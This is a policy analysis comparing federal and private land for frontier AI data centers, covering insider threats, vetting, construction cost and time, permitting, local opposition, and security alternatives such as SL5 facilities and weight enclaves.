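The defense authorization act of December 2024 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of nuclear weapons laboratories and production facilities, unless the Energy Secretary grants a waiver. In a separate bill that year, senators cited about 40,000 foreign citizens with access to the national laboratories in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The ban may affect Amentum's tenant if the data center is near the tritium facilities at Savannah River, which count as weapons production. It probably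 wouldn't apply to a data center elsewhere on the site just because the Energy Department owns the land.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Insiders are hard to stop because the company has already let them in. OpenAI learned this in the fall of 2026 at its San Francisco offices.

Prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room around September 28. The device, a thumb-sized circuit board and microphone wrapped in toilet paper, was placed behind a wall-mounted television. The engineer had worked on the company's product team since July 2025, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the Wall Street Journal.

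OpenAI found the device on September 30. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room about half a dozen times that month, though he wasn't authorized to enter it. The company then installed a camera, and the FBI said it recorded him coming in and checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on October 9. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

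The engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint doesn't explain what he would have done with any recordings. Prosecutors argued for keeping him in custody, citing his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, and a judge agreed that he might flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors also said the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets for his wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked the tickets. His lawyers said the man was a relative by marriage and that the engineer's wife had left because of a visa problem.

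In November a judge ordered the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case released on a $1 million bond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and no court has found that he worked for a foreign government.

A data center on federal land would have made no difference here, since the alleged target was a conversation in an office. Even if OpenAI put all its chips on an Army base, its executives would still meet in San Francisco. If the government swept only the data center for microphones, it would miss the office, where people talk more.

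The case is also fairly good evidence of what a company and the FBI can do on private property. OpenAI found the device itself about two days after it was allegedly planted, and the arrest came nine days later. Neither required federal tenancy. But the engineer had allegedly walked around a restricted area several times before anyone acted, and a company can't know how many devices it has failed to find.

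Google took longer to catch an insider who was copying files. In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. For about a year, Ding had copied text from confidential files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

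Ding's files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, but he could copy them from a laptop, so guards would have had nothing to find in his bag. A guard comparing each face with a photograph, as many federal sites require, might have stopped the badge trick, but the trick only hid where Ding was.

Some applicants may intend to steal from the start. According to Constantin, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they joined. Government investigators could help with both problems because they can check foreign records and intelligence that an employer can't see. Vetting before hiring would do less about an honest employee who comes under pressure years later, so it has to continue after hiring.

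### Vetting and foreign-born staff

A tenant that adopted government-style vetting for all staff could lose many of its best researchers, because security clearances are normally open only to US citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated from papers at a leading AI conference that in 2022 about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. A degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and many of the researchers with Chinese degrees may since have become US citizens. Still, a company that hired only citizens would lose talent to its rivals, including some in China.

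A company that hires only US citizens might be breaking the law. US employers generally can't turn down permanent residents or refugees because of their citizenship status unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. If the government wrote a citizenship requirement into a lease or contract for federal land, the tenant could have a better legal defense for applying it than a company on private land. It is not clear that a lease alone would be enough.

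The usual reply is that few researchers need to enter a data center. They write code and start training runs from an office, while technicians, electricians and guards look after the machines. A tenant could therefore vet a few hundred people at the site strictly without putting its researchers through the same vetting.

Vetting data center staff works against threats that require physical access to the machines, but not against a researcher who can open the weights from a desk in San Francisco. To get the benefit of a vetted data center, the company would also have to stop most researchers from copying the weights remotely, for example by letting them run experiments on a model without being able to download it. A small group would still need fuller access to fix problems, and they would need vetting as thorough as the technicians', wherever they worked. Even with these controls, researchers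 would know the secret training methods.

Besides the few hundred permanent staff, thousands of construction workers may pass through a large campus before any model arrives, and they have access to walls and wiring that nobody can easily inspect later. The United States had this problem in Moscow, where it allowed Soviet workers to make concrete parts for its new embassy. In 1985 American officials found listening devices built into the structure and stopped construction. They eventually had the top floors torn down and replaced, using American workers with security clearances.

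## Whether federal sites cost more and take longer

Two common objections to building on federal land are that it takes longer and that it costs more, and the first is stronger. The Energy Department took 15 months from its first list of sites to choose developers for Paducah and Savannah River, though construction itself may be no slower than on private land. The objection about cost looks weak because most of the money goes on chips, which cost the same everywhere.

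### The price of a gigawatt

Paducah is the easiest federal project to price. Its 1.8 GW campus involves more than $100 billion of private investment, including the power plants, or about $55 billion per gigawatt. According to Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, the 1.8 GW is utility capacity, the electricity the campus can draw, and only about 1.2 GW of it is computing capacity. The price is therefore at least $83 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity.

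Private campuses seem to cost much less than federal ones. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research organization Epoch AI, puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that pays for computer hardware, and the other $14 billion pays for the building, cooling, electrical equipment, construction labor and land.

Epoch AI's records of individual campuses give slightly lower figures. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, its record of a campus in Texas, puts the cost at $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts of computing. *Colossus 2*, on a campus in Memphis, Tennessee, gives $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts. Both work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, as does Epoch's figure for a third campus, which Vantage is building in Texas. Because the figures match so closely, Epoch probably applies a standard cost per megawatt, so they can't show whether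 one site was cheaper to build on than another.

Paducah therefore looks about twice as expensive as a private campus, but some of the difference is the cost of generating and storing electricity. Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center* reports $33.3 billion of promised Japanese funding for 9.2 GW of gas plants at Portsmouth, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Paducah's 2 GW of gas generation would cost about $7 billion. If its batteries cost another $5 billion, the rest of the campus would still cost more than $70 billion per gigawatt of computing.

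Federal land seems unlikely to account for the remaining gap. Brookfield may be planning to buy chips that cost more per megawatt than the Nvidia B200s and B300s in Epoch's estimates. The $100 billion might also include replacement chips, interest or a later phase. And because developers have an incentive to announce the largest total they can defend, the figure may not be a careful budget.

### What could make a federal site more expensive

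The table gives rough sizes for nine possible extra costs. Several rest on assumptions that the following paragraphs explain.

| Cost | Rough size | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | Under $2 million a year for 189 acres | Federal land, in place of a purchase price |
| Environmental review | Usually a few million dollars | Federal involvement, on public or private land |
| Old contamination | Unpublished | The history of the particular site |
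| New power plants and lines | About $4.7 billion per gigawatt of computing | Size of the campus |
| Backup power for a host base | Perhaps $360 million for a base that uses 100 megawatts | Military land |
| Wage rules | About $600 million at Paducah, if they apply | Federal construction contracts |
| Vetted labor | Perhaps $400 million at Paducah | Security standards and the position of the gate |
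| Secure construction | $2.8 billion per gigawatt, if it adds a fifth to non-chip costs | Security standards |
| Payments to local government | About $400 million to $500 million per gigawatt over 15 years | Size of the campus and its tax exemptions |

### Rent, reviews and old contamination

The Energy Department has not published the rent at Portsmouth, but almost any plausible rent would be small compared with the cost of the computers. If SB Energy paid $10,000 an acre each year, more than the average acre of American farmland costs to buy, its 189 federal acres would cost $1.9 million a year, or $95 million over 50 years. The single building planned for that land will probably cost about $20 billion to build and fill with chips.

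Environmental reviews are also cheap by this standard. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Energy Department had paid contractors a median of $1.4 million for an environmental impact statement, the most thorough kind of review. Developers worry more about the time, because such a review can take a year or more.

The Department of Energy skipped a detailed environmental review of the Portsmouth lease by applying a categorical exclusion, according to its *Lease of Real Property (Batch 1 Property) at Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (November 17, 2025). Agencies use these exclusions for types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment.

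Contamination, which is specific to the old nuclear sites, could be a much larger expense. Workers at Paducah have been removing pollution since 1989, according to Fierce Network, and the government has long paid for that. A tenant may still have to test the soil, redesign foundations to avoid polluted ground, or wait for demolition to finish. SB Energy has promised to pay for faster cleanup at Portsmouth, but the amount isn't public.

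The Department of Energy's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (April 2026) describes the Portsmouth parcel as already leased, so this assessment came after the lease. The department has studied its own pollution there for decades, so SB Energy probably had a fair idea of what was in the ground. The regulations governing the lease also let the department protect a tenant against claims over pollution the tenant didn't cause. The seller of an old private factory may not offer that protection, though a company buying clean farmland may not need it.

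### Power for the campus and the base

Power plants and lines are the largest item in the table, and most of their cost comes from the size of the campus. SB Energy will spend $4.2 billion on transmission lines and substations at Portsmouth. Including the gas plants, the total is about $4.7 billion for each of the 8 GW of computing that OpenAI has leased.

An 8 GW campus on private land would need similar plants. Abilene has its own gas power station, and Colossus 2 runs partly on gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

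Building on federal land can reduce this cost. SB Energy said in its stock market filing that the lines at Portsmouth have spare capacity partly because the uranium enrichment plant there, once a huge user of electricity, has closed. A closed, privately owned aluminum smelter could also leave spare capacity, but few private sites ever used as much power as an enrichment plant.

Funding for the gas plants is not certain. SB Energy said it had no agreement with any government body on their funding, construction or ownership, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A SoftBank affiliate would operate the plants for a vehicle owned jointly by the US Commerce Department and a Japanese government entity. If that funding fell through, someone else would have to provide more than $30 billion.

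Data centers on military land may have an extra duty. The Army's November 2026 solicitation requires tenants to be able to power the host base for 14 days in a blackout (Udinmwen, 2026, *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers*). If a base used 100 megawatts, the extra capacity would cost about $360 million at Portsmouth's price for gas plants. The cost could be much lower, because a developer could cut power to some of its own computers and send it to the base. The developer would still need two weeks of stored fuel or a gas pipeline that it trusted to keep working.

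### Workers and secure construction

The Davis-Bacon Act requires builders on federal construction contracts to pay at least the local prevailing wage. The act may not apply to a private data center on leased land. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that it did not cover CityCenterDC, a private development on land leased from the District of Columbia, because the city had not contracted for the construction and the project was not a public work. The act could still apply to rooms built for the Army.

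The Department of Energy expects about 8,000 construction jobs at Paducah. If each job cost an employer $150,000 a year for five years, labor would cost $6 billion. A wage rule that raised pay by 10 percent would add $600 million, less than 1 percent of the investment. The true increase might be closer to zero, since a project that needs thousands of electricians in western Kentucky will have to pay well even without the rule.

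The government's most thorough background investigation costs roughly $6,000, so vetting 8,000 workers would cost about $48 million. Delays at the gate could cost more. If each worker lost half an hour of an eight-hour day to searches, the lost labor would be worth $375 million over five years. A campus outside the base's fence would avoid these delays unless its private owner ran the same checks.

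Finding enough people who can pass is a more serious problem. Skilled trades are already short of workers, and a citizenship requirement would shrink the supply further. Contractors with federal experience could help a little. SB Energy's contractors at Portsmouth include Bechtel, according to ENR, and Bechtel has managed secret and nuclear projects for the government for decades.

There are few public figures on what it costs to build a frontier data center that can resist a foreign intelligence service. The work might include shielded rooms, supervised crews and inspections of every wall before workers close it. If these measures raised Epoch's figure for non-chip costs, $14 billion per gigawatt, by a fifth, they would add $2.8 billion per gigawatt, or about 6 percent of the total cost. A tenant that wanted the same protection on private land would pay most of this too.

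### Payments to local governments

Pike County's draft agreement with SB Energy shows how much a county can ask for. Besides the $1.5 billion in place of property tax and the $300 million in upfront payments, Pike County proposed two smaller-known items:

- a guarantee of $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion in local sales tax over 15 years, even if the state exempts the computers from sales tax
- a fund of up to $6 million for the county's own costs in dealing with the project.

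All four total $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion, or roughly 1 percent of the cost of building 8 GW of computing. The parties were still discussing the conditions of the sales-tax guarantee, and the upfront payments depend on a new port authority exempting construction materials from sales tax.

SB Energy would make most of these payments in exchange for tax exemptions, so it may pay less than it would in full taxes. It would owe them because the campus is large and includes private land. A project entirely on federal land might owe less, though it would still need the county's roads, schools and goodwill.

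### Time to the first computers

In April 2025, the Department of Energy set a target of starting construction that year. It missed that target, and it will probably miss its target of having data centers in operation by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's records allow a comparison with private campuses. Epoch says it measures construction time from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction. It counts until the first sign of running computers or, more often, until a finished building has its cooling and power equipment. The dates are approximate because high-resolution images are infrequent. Epoch also estimates some capacities from cooling equipment, and these estimates could be off by a factor of two.

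| Campus | Land clearing | First capacity | Time to first capacity | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, private | May 2024 | 103 megawatts, September 2025 | 16 months | 824 megawatts after 29 months |
| Colossus 2, private | February 2025 | 239 megawatts, October 2025 | 8 months | 946 megawatts after 15 months |
| Portsmouth, part federal | October–November 2026 | 800 megawatts, planned for 2028 | 14 to 26 months | 8,024 megawatts planned for 2032 |
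| Paducah, federal | Not known to have started | No date announced | Unclear | 1.2 GW of computing planned for 2031 or 2032 |

Colossus 2 is an unusually hard standard to match. Its developer saved months of construction by putting computers in an existing building, and it cleared land beside that building. It also brought in turbines and batteries rather than wait for the grid to supply all the power. An agency could similarly offer an empty warehouse on a base, but solicitations so far have concentrated on open land.

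Abilene is a better match for Portsmouth because its buildings were new. However, the site already had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022, which its owners expanded in 2024, so the first two buildings had power. Satellite images from September 2025 showed that the larger substation for the rest of the campus was still unfinished.

If SB Energy meets its schedule, Portsmouth's first 800 megawatts will come online at a pace between those of Colossus 2 and Abilene. But Cape Fear Advisors reported that satellite images from early November showed cleared land near the first two building sites and no foundations. SB Energy has also never operated a data center, as Latitude Media pointed out in *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026).

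The Army's target for Fort Bliss is 100 megawatts by the end of 2027, about 21 months after it chose Carlyle. That is little time for an environmental review, a signed lease and a new power source.

Some private campuses are also slow to open. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, would open in January 2028. It projects that the tenth building at the Vantage campus in Texas will open in November 2028, bringing that campus's total to 1.4 GW.

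### The year before construction

The federal sites fell behind before land clearing began, a period the comparison from land clearing leaves out. A private company can buy a farm as soon as the farmer agrees to a price, whereas the Energy Department spent 15 months listing sites, inviting bids and choosing developers for Paducah and Savannah River. At Paducah, about eight months passed between the request for offers and the choice of developer. Both developers still had to agree on leases after they were chosen.

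Public ownership causes some of this delay. Officials have to give companies a fair chance to bid, check who owns them and show that the government is getting a reasonable return. But private developers also spend months finding land, negotiating with utilities and getting zoning approval. Epoch doesn't count that time, so the gap is probably smaller than 15 months.

At Portsmouth the department moved faster. It finished its environmental paperwork for the lease in November 2025, and an SB Energy subsidiary had the land by February 2026. Clearing began eight or nine months later. In October, SB Energy said that clearing and grading would begin within weeks, according to Baxtel. In the meantime it had signed OpenAI as a tenant, arranged financial backing from Nvidia and applied for permits on the private land. A project on a private site would also need a tenant, financing and permits.

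### Time per gigawatt

Total construction time is a misleading way to compare a very large campus with a smaller one. Portsmouth is a six-year construction project (Shillcock, 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*), but it is almost ten times the size of Abilene.

Dividing the months since land clearing by the gigawatts of computing gives about 35 months per gigawatt at Abilene and 16 at Colossus 2. Portsmouth's plan gives only eight or nine. A bigger campus can have several buildings under construction at once, so it can add more computing in the same number of months even if its crews work no faster than those in Memphis.

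Paducah looks slow by this measure. Construction may not have begun, so the only available starting point is the July 2026 announcement. Completion in 2031 or 2032 would come 53 to 77 months later for 1.2 GW, or roughly 44 to 64 months per gigawatt. The figures for the other campuses would also be higher if measured from their announcements. Still, Abilene went from bare ground to 824 MW in under two and a half years, so federal procedure alone probably doesn't explain a five-year schedule. The developers may have to wait for gas turbines, which are in short supply, or may intend to add computing as customers appear.

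Portsmouth would have to grow unusually fast to finish in 2032 as planned. It would have to add about 1.8 GW of computing a year for four years, whereas Abilene added about 0.7 GW a year and Colossus 2 about 1.1 GW a year after their first buildings opened.

Power looks like the main obstacle. In late November, Cape Fear Advisors reported that one of the gas plants (1.77 GW) had state hearings scheduled for December and January, and that a 5 GW plant was still at the pre-application stage. Nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline by November 12. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to step back from reservations for power equipment, although SB Energy says it still has access to enough turbines.

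These difficulties would exist on private land too. An eight-gigawatt campus needs more electricity than most American cities, and few places in the country could supply it from the existing grid.

### How federal land can save time

According to NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land*, Energy Department officials say developers can build more quickly on federal land because permits are fast-tracked. The article also notes that many of the sites already have expensive transmission equipment.

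Trump changed several permitting rules in his July 2025 order on data centers:

- Agencies must look for more types of action that can qualify for a categorical exclusion.
- Federal aid that covers less than half of a project's cost does not, by default, trigger a federal environmental review.
- The Environmental Protection Agency must identify polluted sites that developers could reuse, and propose faster air and water permits.
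- The Army Corps of Engineers must consider a standard permit for data centers that disturb streams and wetlands.
- Large data center projects can join the FAST-41 permitting program.

Most of these changes also help projects on private land, since those may need a wetlands permit or a federal loan. The first and third changes are the most useful for old Energy Department sites.

The Portsmouth campus is close to a natural experiment because it includes both federal and private land. The department cleared the lease of the federal parcel with a categorical exclusion, and the tenant had a lease about three months later. For the private land, SB Energy applied to the Army Corps for a permit on May 27, 2026. After an extension in September, the target date for finishing the review is January 29, 2027, according to the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026). The review would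 then take eight months from the application. The dashboard describes the area as about 1,300 acres with two data center buildings.

The federal parcel was clearly faster, but the two approvals covered different things. The exclusion applied to the lease, while the Army Corps permit covers physical damage to streams and wetlands. Such damage would need a permit on federal land too. SB Energy may have been able to choose a dry, previously disturbed parcel inside the federal site, which is an advantage of old industrial land regardless of who owns it.

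It was also the private land that received FAST-41 treatment. In *Portsmouth Data Center*, its application to the program, SB Energy asked for help with the Army Corps permit on the private property and said it needed no help from the Energy Department at that point. So a developer can get coordinated federal permitting without renting land from the government.

### Bans, lawsuits and leases that can end

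Federal land may be most valuable to a developer where local people don't want a data center. In an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, up sharply from four months earlier, according to Cook. Opposition was strongest among people under 30.

Private campuses already face this opposition. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI's partners are building a campus, has banned future data centers, and local people oppose another OpenAI site in Michigan, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Memphis, home of Colossus 2, has considered a 12-month moratorium on new data centers. In October its council voted seven to five to postpone the decision a second time, according to Baxtel's *xAI*.

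A county generally can't use zoning to stop the federal government from building on its own land. It's less clear whether that limit also applies when a private company leases the land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed California to require an environmental permit from a private company mining in a national forest. A state or county might therefore be able to regulate a data center's air pollution, water use or noise, even if it couldn't block construction.

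State and local officials can slow a project in other ways. At Paducah, Kentucky's utility regulator must approve the electricity agreement. Portsmouth's gas plants and transmission lines need state approval, and most of the campus is on private land, which has no federal protection from local rules. Pounds does not report that the county moratoriums around Oak Ridge influenced the department's decision to turn down bids there, though they are unlikely to have encouraged developers.

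Data center projects on military bases also face political opposition. Residents, a tribe and members of Congress have objected to those at Fort Bliss and Dugway. Shortly before the Army announced its nine-base offer, the advocacy group Veterans for Public Lands asked for a nationwide pause on data centers on public land, according to Cook.

Opponents can also go to court or file an administrative appeal. An administrative judge has already frozen the approval of the Nevada data center on open public land. At Portsmouth, a challenger might argue that the department chose the wrong exclusion. The one it used, for property transfers, is meant for cases where the new use won't significantly change the land's effect on the environment, and putting a 472-megawatt data center on the site of a closed plant is arguably a big change. But the plant used to consume enormous amounts of power, and in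 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer heavily to agencies' judgments in environmental reviews. Such a lawsuit might fail but still delay the project.

Lenders may worry most about having the federal government as landlord. The Trump administration has tried to halt offshore wind farms on federal leases. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* warned that if the courts allow this, a later administration could do the same to a data center. A company that owns its site can still lose a permit, but is less likely to lose the land.

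That risk makes borrowing more expensive even if nothing goes wrong. If lenders charged half a percentage point more on the $14 billion per gigawatt that isn't spent on chips, the developer would pay an extra $70 million per gigawatt each year, far more than a plausible rent. A lease with strict limits on termination, or a promise of compensation, would reduce that premium.

### What a delay costs

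SB Energy's contracts give a rough price for a year of data center space. In its filing, the company reported $430 billion of future data center revenue under contract, according to Latitude Media. It has 8.8 GW of data centers under contract or construction, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), in *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진*. Spread over 20-year leases, that is:

$430 billion / (8.8 GW × 20 years) ≈ $2.4 billion per gigawatt per year

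This is the landlord's revenue and excludes the chips. An AI company that has already bought its chips also loses the use of them. Epoch puts hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt, and IFP assumed a four-year life, so the chips lose about $7.5 billion in value per gigawatt each year. Space and chips together come to nearly $10 billion per gigawatt per year, before electricity. An AI company would need to earn at least that much from computing to break even, so the total is a conservative estimate of lost revenue.

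| Computing delayed | Six months, rent only | Six months, rent and idle chips | Twelve months, rent only | Twelve months, rent and idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $1.2 billion | $5.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Portsmouth's first 800 megawatts | $1.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| All of Paducah, 1.2 GW | $1.5 billion | $6.0 billion | $2.9 billion | $11.9 billion |

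At Paducah, a year's delay with the chips still in boxes would cost almost 12 percent of the announced investment. The assumed $2.8 billion per gigawatt for secure construction is less than four months of such a delay would cost. Opening a federal site four months early could therefore cover that expense, but a year's delay would lose far more than the site could save on land or permits.

The lower figures are more realistic when a developer expects the delay, because it can postpone its chip order and may get better chips by waiting. An AI company can also rent computing during the delay. The owner of the Colossus campuses rents more than half of its cluster to rival AI companies, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai. But renting may be expensive for a company that needs hundreds of megawatts in one place. Elon Musk wrote in late November that rental prices were rising for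 large blocks of computing and falling for small ones, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

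## Other ways to buy the same protection

A company can get a wide buffer, a strong building or help from counterintelligence officers without renting federal land. It can buy land for the buffer, build to a higher standard, accept federal help at a private site, or keep only its most sensitive models in a guarded facility. The table gives rough figures for a 1 GW campus.

| Option | Added cost | How soon | Threats it meets best | Main gap |
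|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal site | Much the same as for a high-standard private building, plus any delay | The Energy Department took 15 months to choose developers for two sites | Watchers and intruders, if the parcel is deep inside a guarded site | Networks, staff and suppliers |
| Private site with 2 kilometers of buffer | About $60 million, plus patrols | Months, during design | Watchers, stray signals, break-ins | Networks, staff and suppliers |
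| Private site built to a high standard | $2.8 billion, if it adds a fifth to non-chip costs | Up to two years or more | Most kinds of attack | Vetting without government records |
| Federal support at a private site | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Months for advice; guards may need a new law | Recruited staff, hostile investors, overlooked weaknesses | The land next door |
| Small guarded facility of 100 megawatts | $0.3 billion to $1.4 billion | About 16 months of construction | Theft of the weights kept inside | Copies that serve customers |

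### Buying the land around a private site

Land is cheap compared with computers. If a campus fills one square kilometer and its owner wants 2 kilometers of controlled ground on every side, the owner would need another 24 square kilometers, or about 5,900 acres. At $10,000 an acre, well above the average price of farmland, the land would cost about $60 million, or roughly 0.14 percent of Epoch AI's cost estimate for a gigawatt campus. The owner could also sell the land later.

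This buffer would be more than six times as wide as the 310 meters around a building in the middle of the Oak Ridge parcel. Patrols would cost more over time than the land. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people, so ten posts would need 50 guards, who would cost perhaps $5 million a year.

Matching the largest federal sites is harder. At $10,000 an acre, an area the size of Savannah River would cost about $2 billion, which a large AI company could afford. But the government assembled that site in the early 1950s by forcing owners to sell, and about 6,000 people had to move. A data center company generally can't force anyone to sell, so one owner who refuses could leave a hole in the buffer. It also can't close a county road without the county's agreement.

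*Data Center Security Principles* (2026), from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, advises companies to involve their security staff before they buy land or sign a lease. Those staff should consider present and future neighbors, and whether the site can meet its physical security standards without very expensive extra measures. This may lead a company to a quiet site where it needs to buy very little buffer land. The check would also be useful before a federal lease, since a parcel at the edge of a base may have worse neighbors than a farm does.

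A private buffer helps against the same threats as a federal buffer of the same width, as long as someone patrols it. However, private guards have fewer powers than federal ones.

### Building to a higher standard

Data center owners normally spend 5 percent or less of their construction budgets on physical security, and major companies building at scale sometimes spend less than 1 percent, according to Dunton's *Securing Data Centers* (2025). With Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt for non-chip costs, 1 to 5 percent is $140 million to $700 million. The $2.8 billion assumed for secure construction is at least four times as much.

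Dunton writes for the same trade association, whose members sell security equipment, so they have a financial interest in the complaint about low budgets. But the report describes specific failures, such as cameras mounted too high to recognize faces and fences that aren't working when the data center opens. Many operators now start up one part of a campus while crews are still building the next. Portsmouth, with 17 buildings due over several years, would have this problem whether it was on federal or private land.

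RAND's security levels 4 and 5 (SL4 and SL5) are meant to stop its class 4 and class 5 attackers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, quotes an AI security expert's estimate that SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment". The expert thought SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Several teams studying whether an existing data center could reach SL5 had tentatively concluded that it couldn't.

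The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes such a building. The computers would be on a network with no outside connections, in rooms that follow US intelligence agencies' construction rules for protecting secrets. Anyone entering a sensitive area unescorted would need the highest level of vetting, and two people would have to be present. The company's security chief would approve the building, and company vetting would replace government clearances. The design does not depend on who owns the land, and the network could extend to offices in San Francisco if they met the same requirements.

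The draft's goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. On the current path, that may be too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says AI will likely be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

Even a secure building would leave two gaps. The draft leaves open whether private vetting is enough against the most capable states, and it notes that the makers of current AI chips don't design their protections to withstand physical attack. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that state-proof security would slow research a lot, including safety research. If so, the slowdown could be a bigger drawback than the expense of construction, and moving to federal land wouldn't avoid it.

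### Sending federal help to private sites

Expert advice may offer the most protection for the money. Harris and Harris visited a data center with former special forces operators, who found a way to disable a $2 billion facility for $20,000 to $30,000. Its security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris estimated that fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Outsiders can't check these numbers because the details were removed from the public version, but the fix would be worth making even at ten times the cost.

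IFP proposed that the government provide this kind of help routinely. Agencies would give data center builders contacts in the intelligence community, test their defenses with simulated attacks, screen staff and help protect equipment shipments. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 already allows much of this on private land but doesn't guarantee it.

The direct cost would be small. Thorough background checks on 1,000 people would cost about $6 million at the government's usual price. A hundred federal guards might cost another $20 million a year. Agencies could start giving advice within months if they had enough staff.

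Providing guards would take longer, because Energy Department guards can protect only certain federal property and Congress would probably have to extend their powers. Owners of nuclear power plants hire private armed guards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the requirements and tests the guards with mock attacks. A similar system for frontier AI data centers could give private sites a tested guard force without making the guards federal employees.

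Support for more federal involvement is fairly broad. The American Security Project wants agencies to coordinate threat assessments and emergency response through a single mechanism. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told a House subcommittee that the resilience of data centers deserves as much attention as their construction, according to Bloomberg Government.

Counterintelligence officers would struggle to help a company whose employees were afraid to speak to them. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that AI labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

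### A small guarded facility for the weights

A company could also spend heavily on securing one small facility and leave its other data centers much as they are. At a 100-megawatt facility, raising non-chip costs by a fifth would add $280 million. Doubling them would add $1.4 billion, half the assumed cost of securing a full gigawatt. If construction went as quickly as at Abilene, the 100 megawatts would take about 16 months from land clearing.

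The SL5 draft includes something similar called a Weight Enclave, an inner zone within a single building for the computers that have direct access to the most sensitive weights. The hardware limits how fast data can leave, so a thief who defeated every software control would still need a long time to copy the weights. At one megabit per second, for example, copying one terabyte would take about three months.

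A 100-megawatt facility cannot protect copies of a model stored elsewhere. If a new model needs a gigawatt for training, the facility can protect the finished file but not the copy in the training cluster. Splitting the training among several small enclaves may not work either, because the draft requires large transfers between them to be made on encrypted drives.

Serving customers creates the same problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness, that data centers that run models need the same intense security as those that train them. The SL5 draft answers that a company close to automating AI research might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That company could keep the model in-house, which isn't an option for one that depends on selling its best model to millions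 of people.

The facility would also be an obvious target for sabotage. Harris and Harris point out that if an enemy destroyed it during a race to build better AI, the company would have to stop work or move the model somewhere less secure. A second guarded facility would solve this but double the cost.

A small facility might be the best use of federal land. The Energy Department's guarded parcels of 45 to 50 acres were too small for the huge campuses it has pursued, but one could probably hold a 100-megawatt building if enough power were available.

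### What the advocates say about location

Most of the people calling for much stronger AI security care more about the building, its staff and its networks than about who owns the land. Even the best-known proposal for special zones doesn't depend on federal ownership. IFP wanted the government to help companies build clusters of at least 5 GW in "Special Compute Zones" by speeding up permits and helping to finance power plants. In return, companies would have to invest in security. *Compute in America*, a talk by Datta, who co-wrote the proposal, describes the same exchange. Besides federal land, the zones could include retiring coal plants and places with good geothermal resources.

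Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI recommend undeveloped sites far from cities, for example in "Middle America". They argue that a remote site is harder for spies to watch or infiltrate, and that an attack there would harm fewer bystanders. A large private farm would meet these criteria better than the Fort Bliss parcel next to El Paso. They suggest that the Energy Department oversee a national AI project, but most of the specialists they consulted thought the government would be bad at managing such a project day to day.

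Aschenbrenner comes closest to asking for a military base. He wants data centers to be disconnected from networks and to have physical security "on par with most secure military bases", including fortifications and an on-site response team. But he is describing a level of protection, and a company wouldn't get it by leasing a parcel outside a base's fence. He also thought securing AI companies' methods was more urgent than securing their model weights, and spies could learn those methods at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows.

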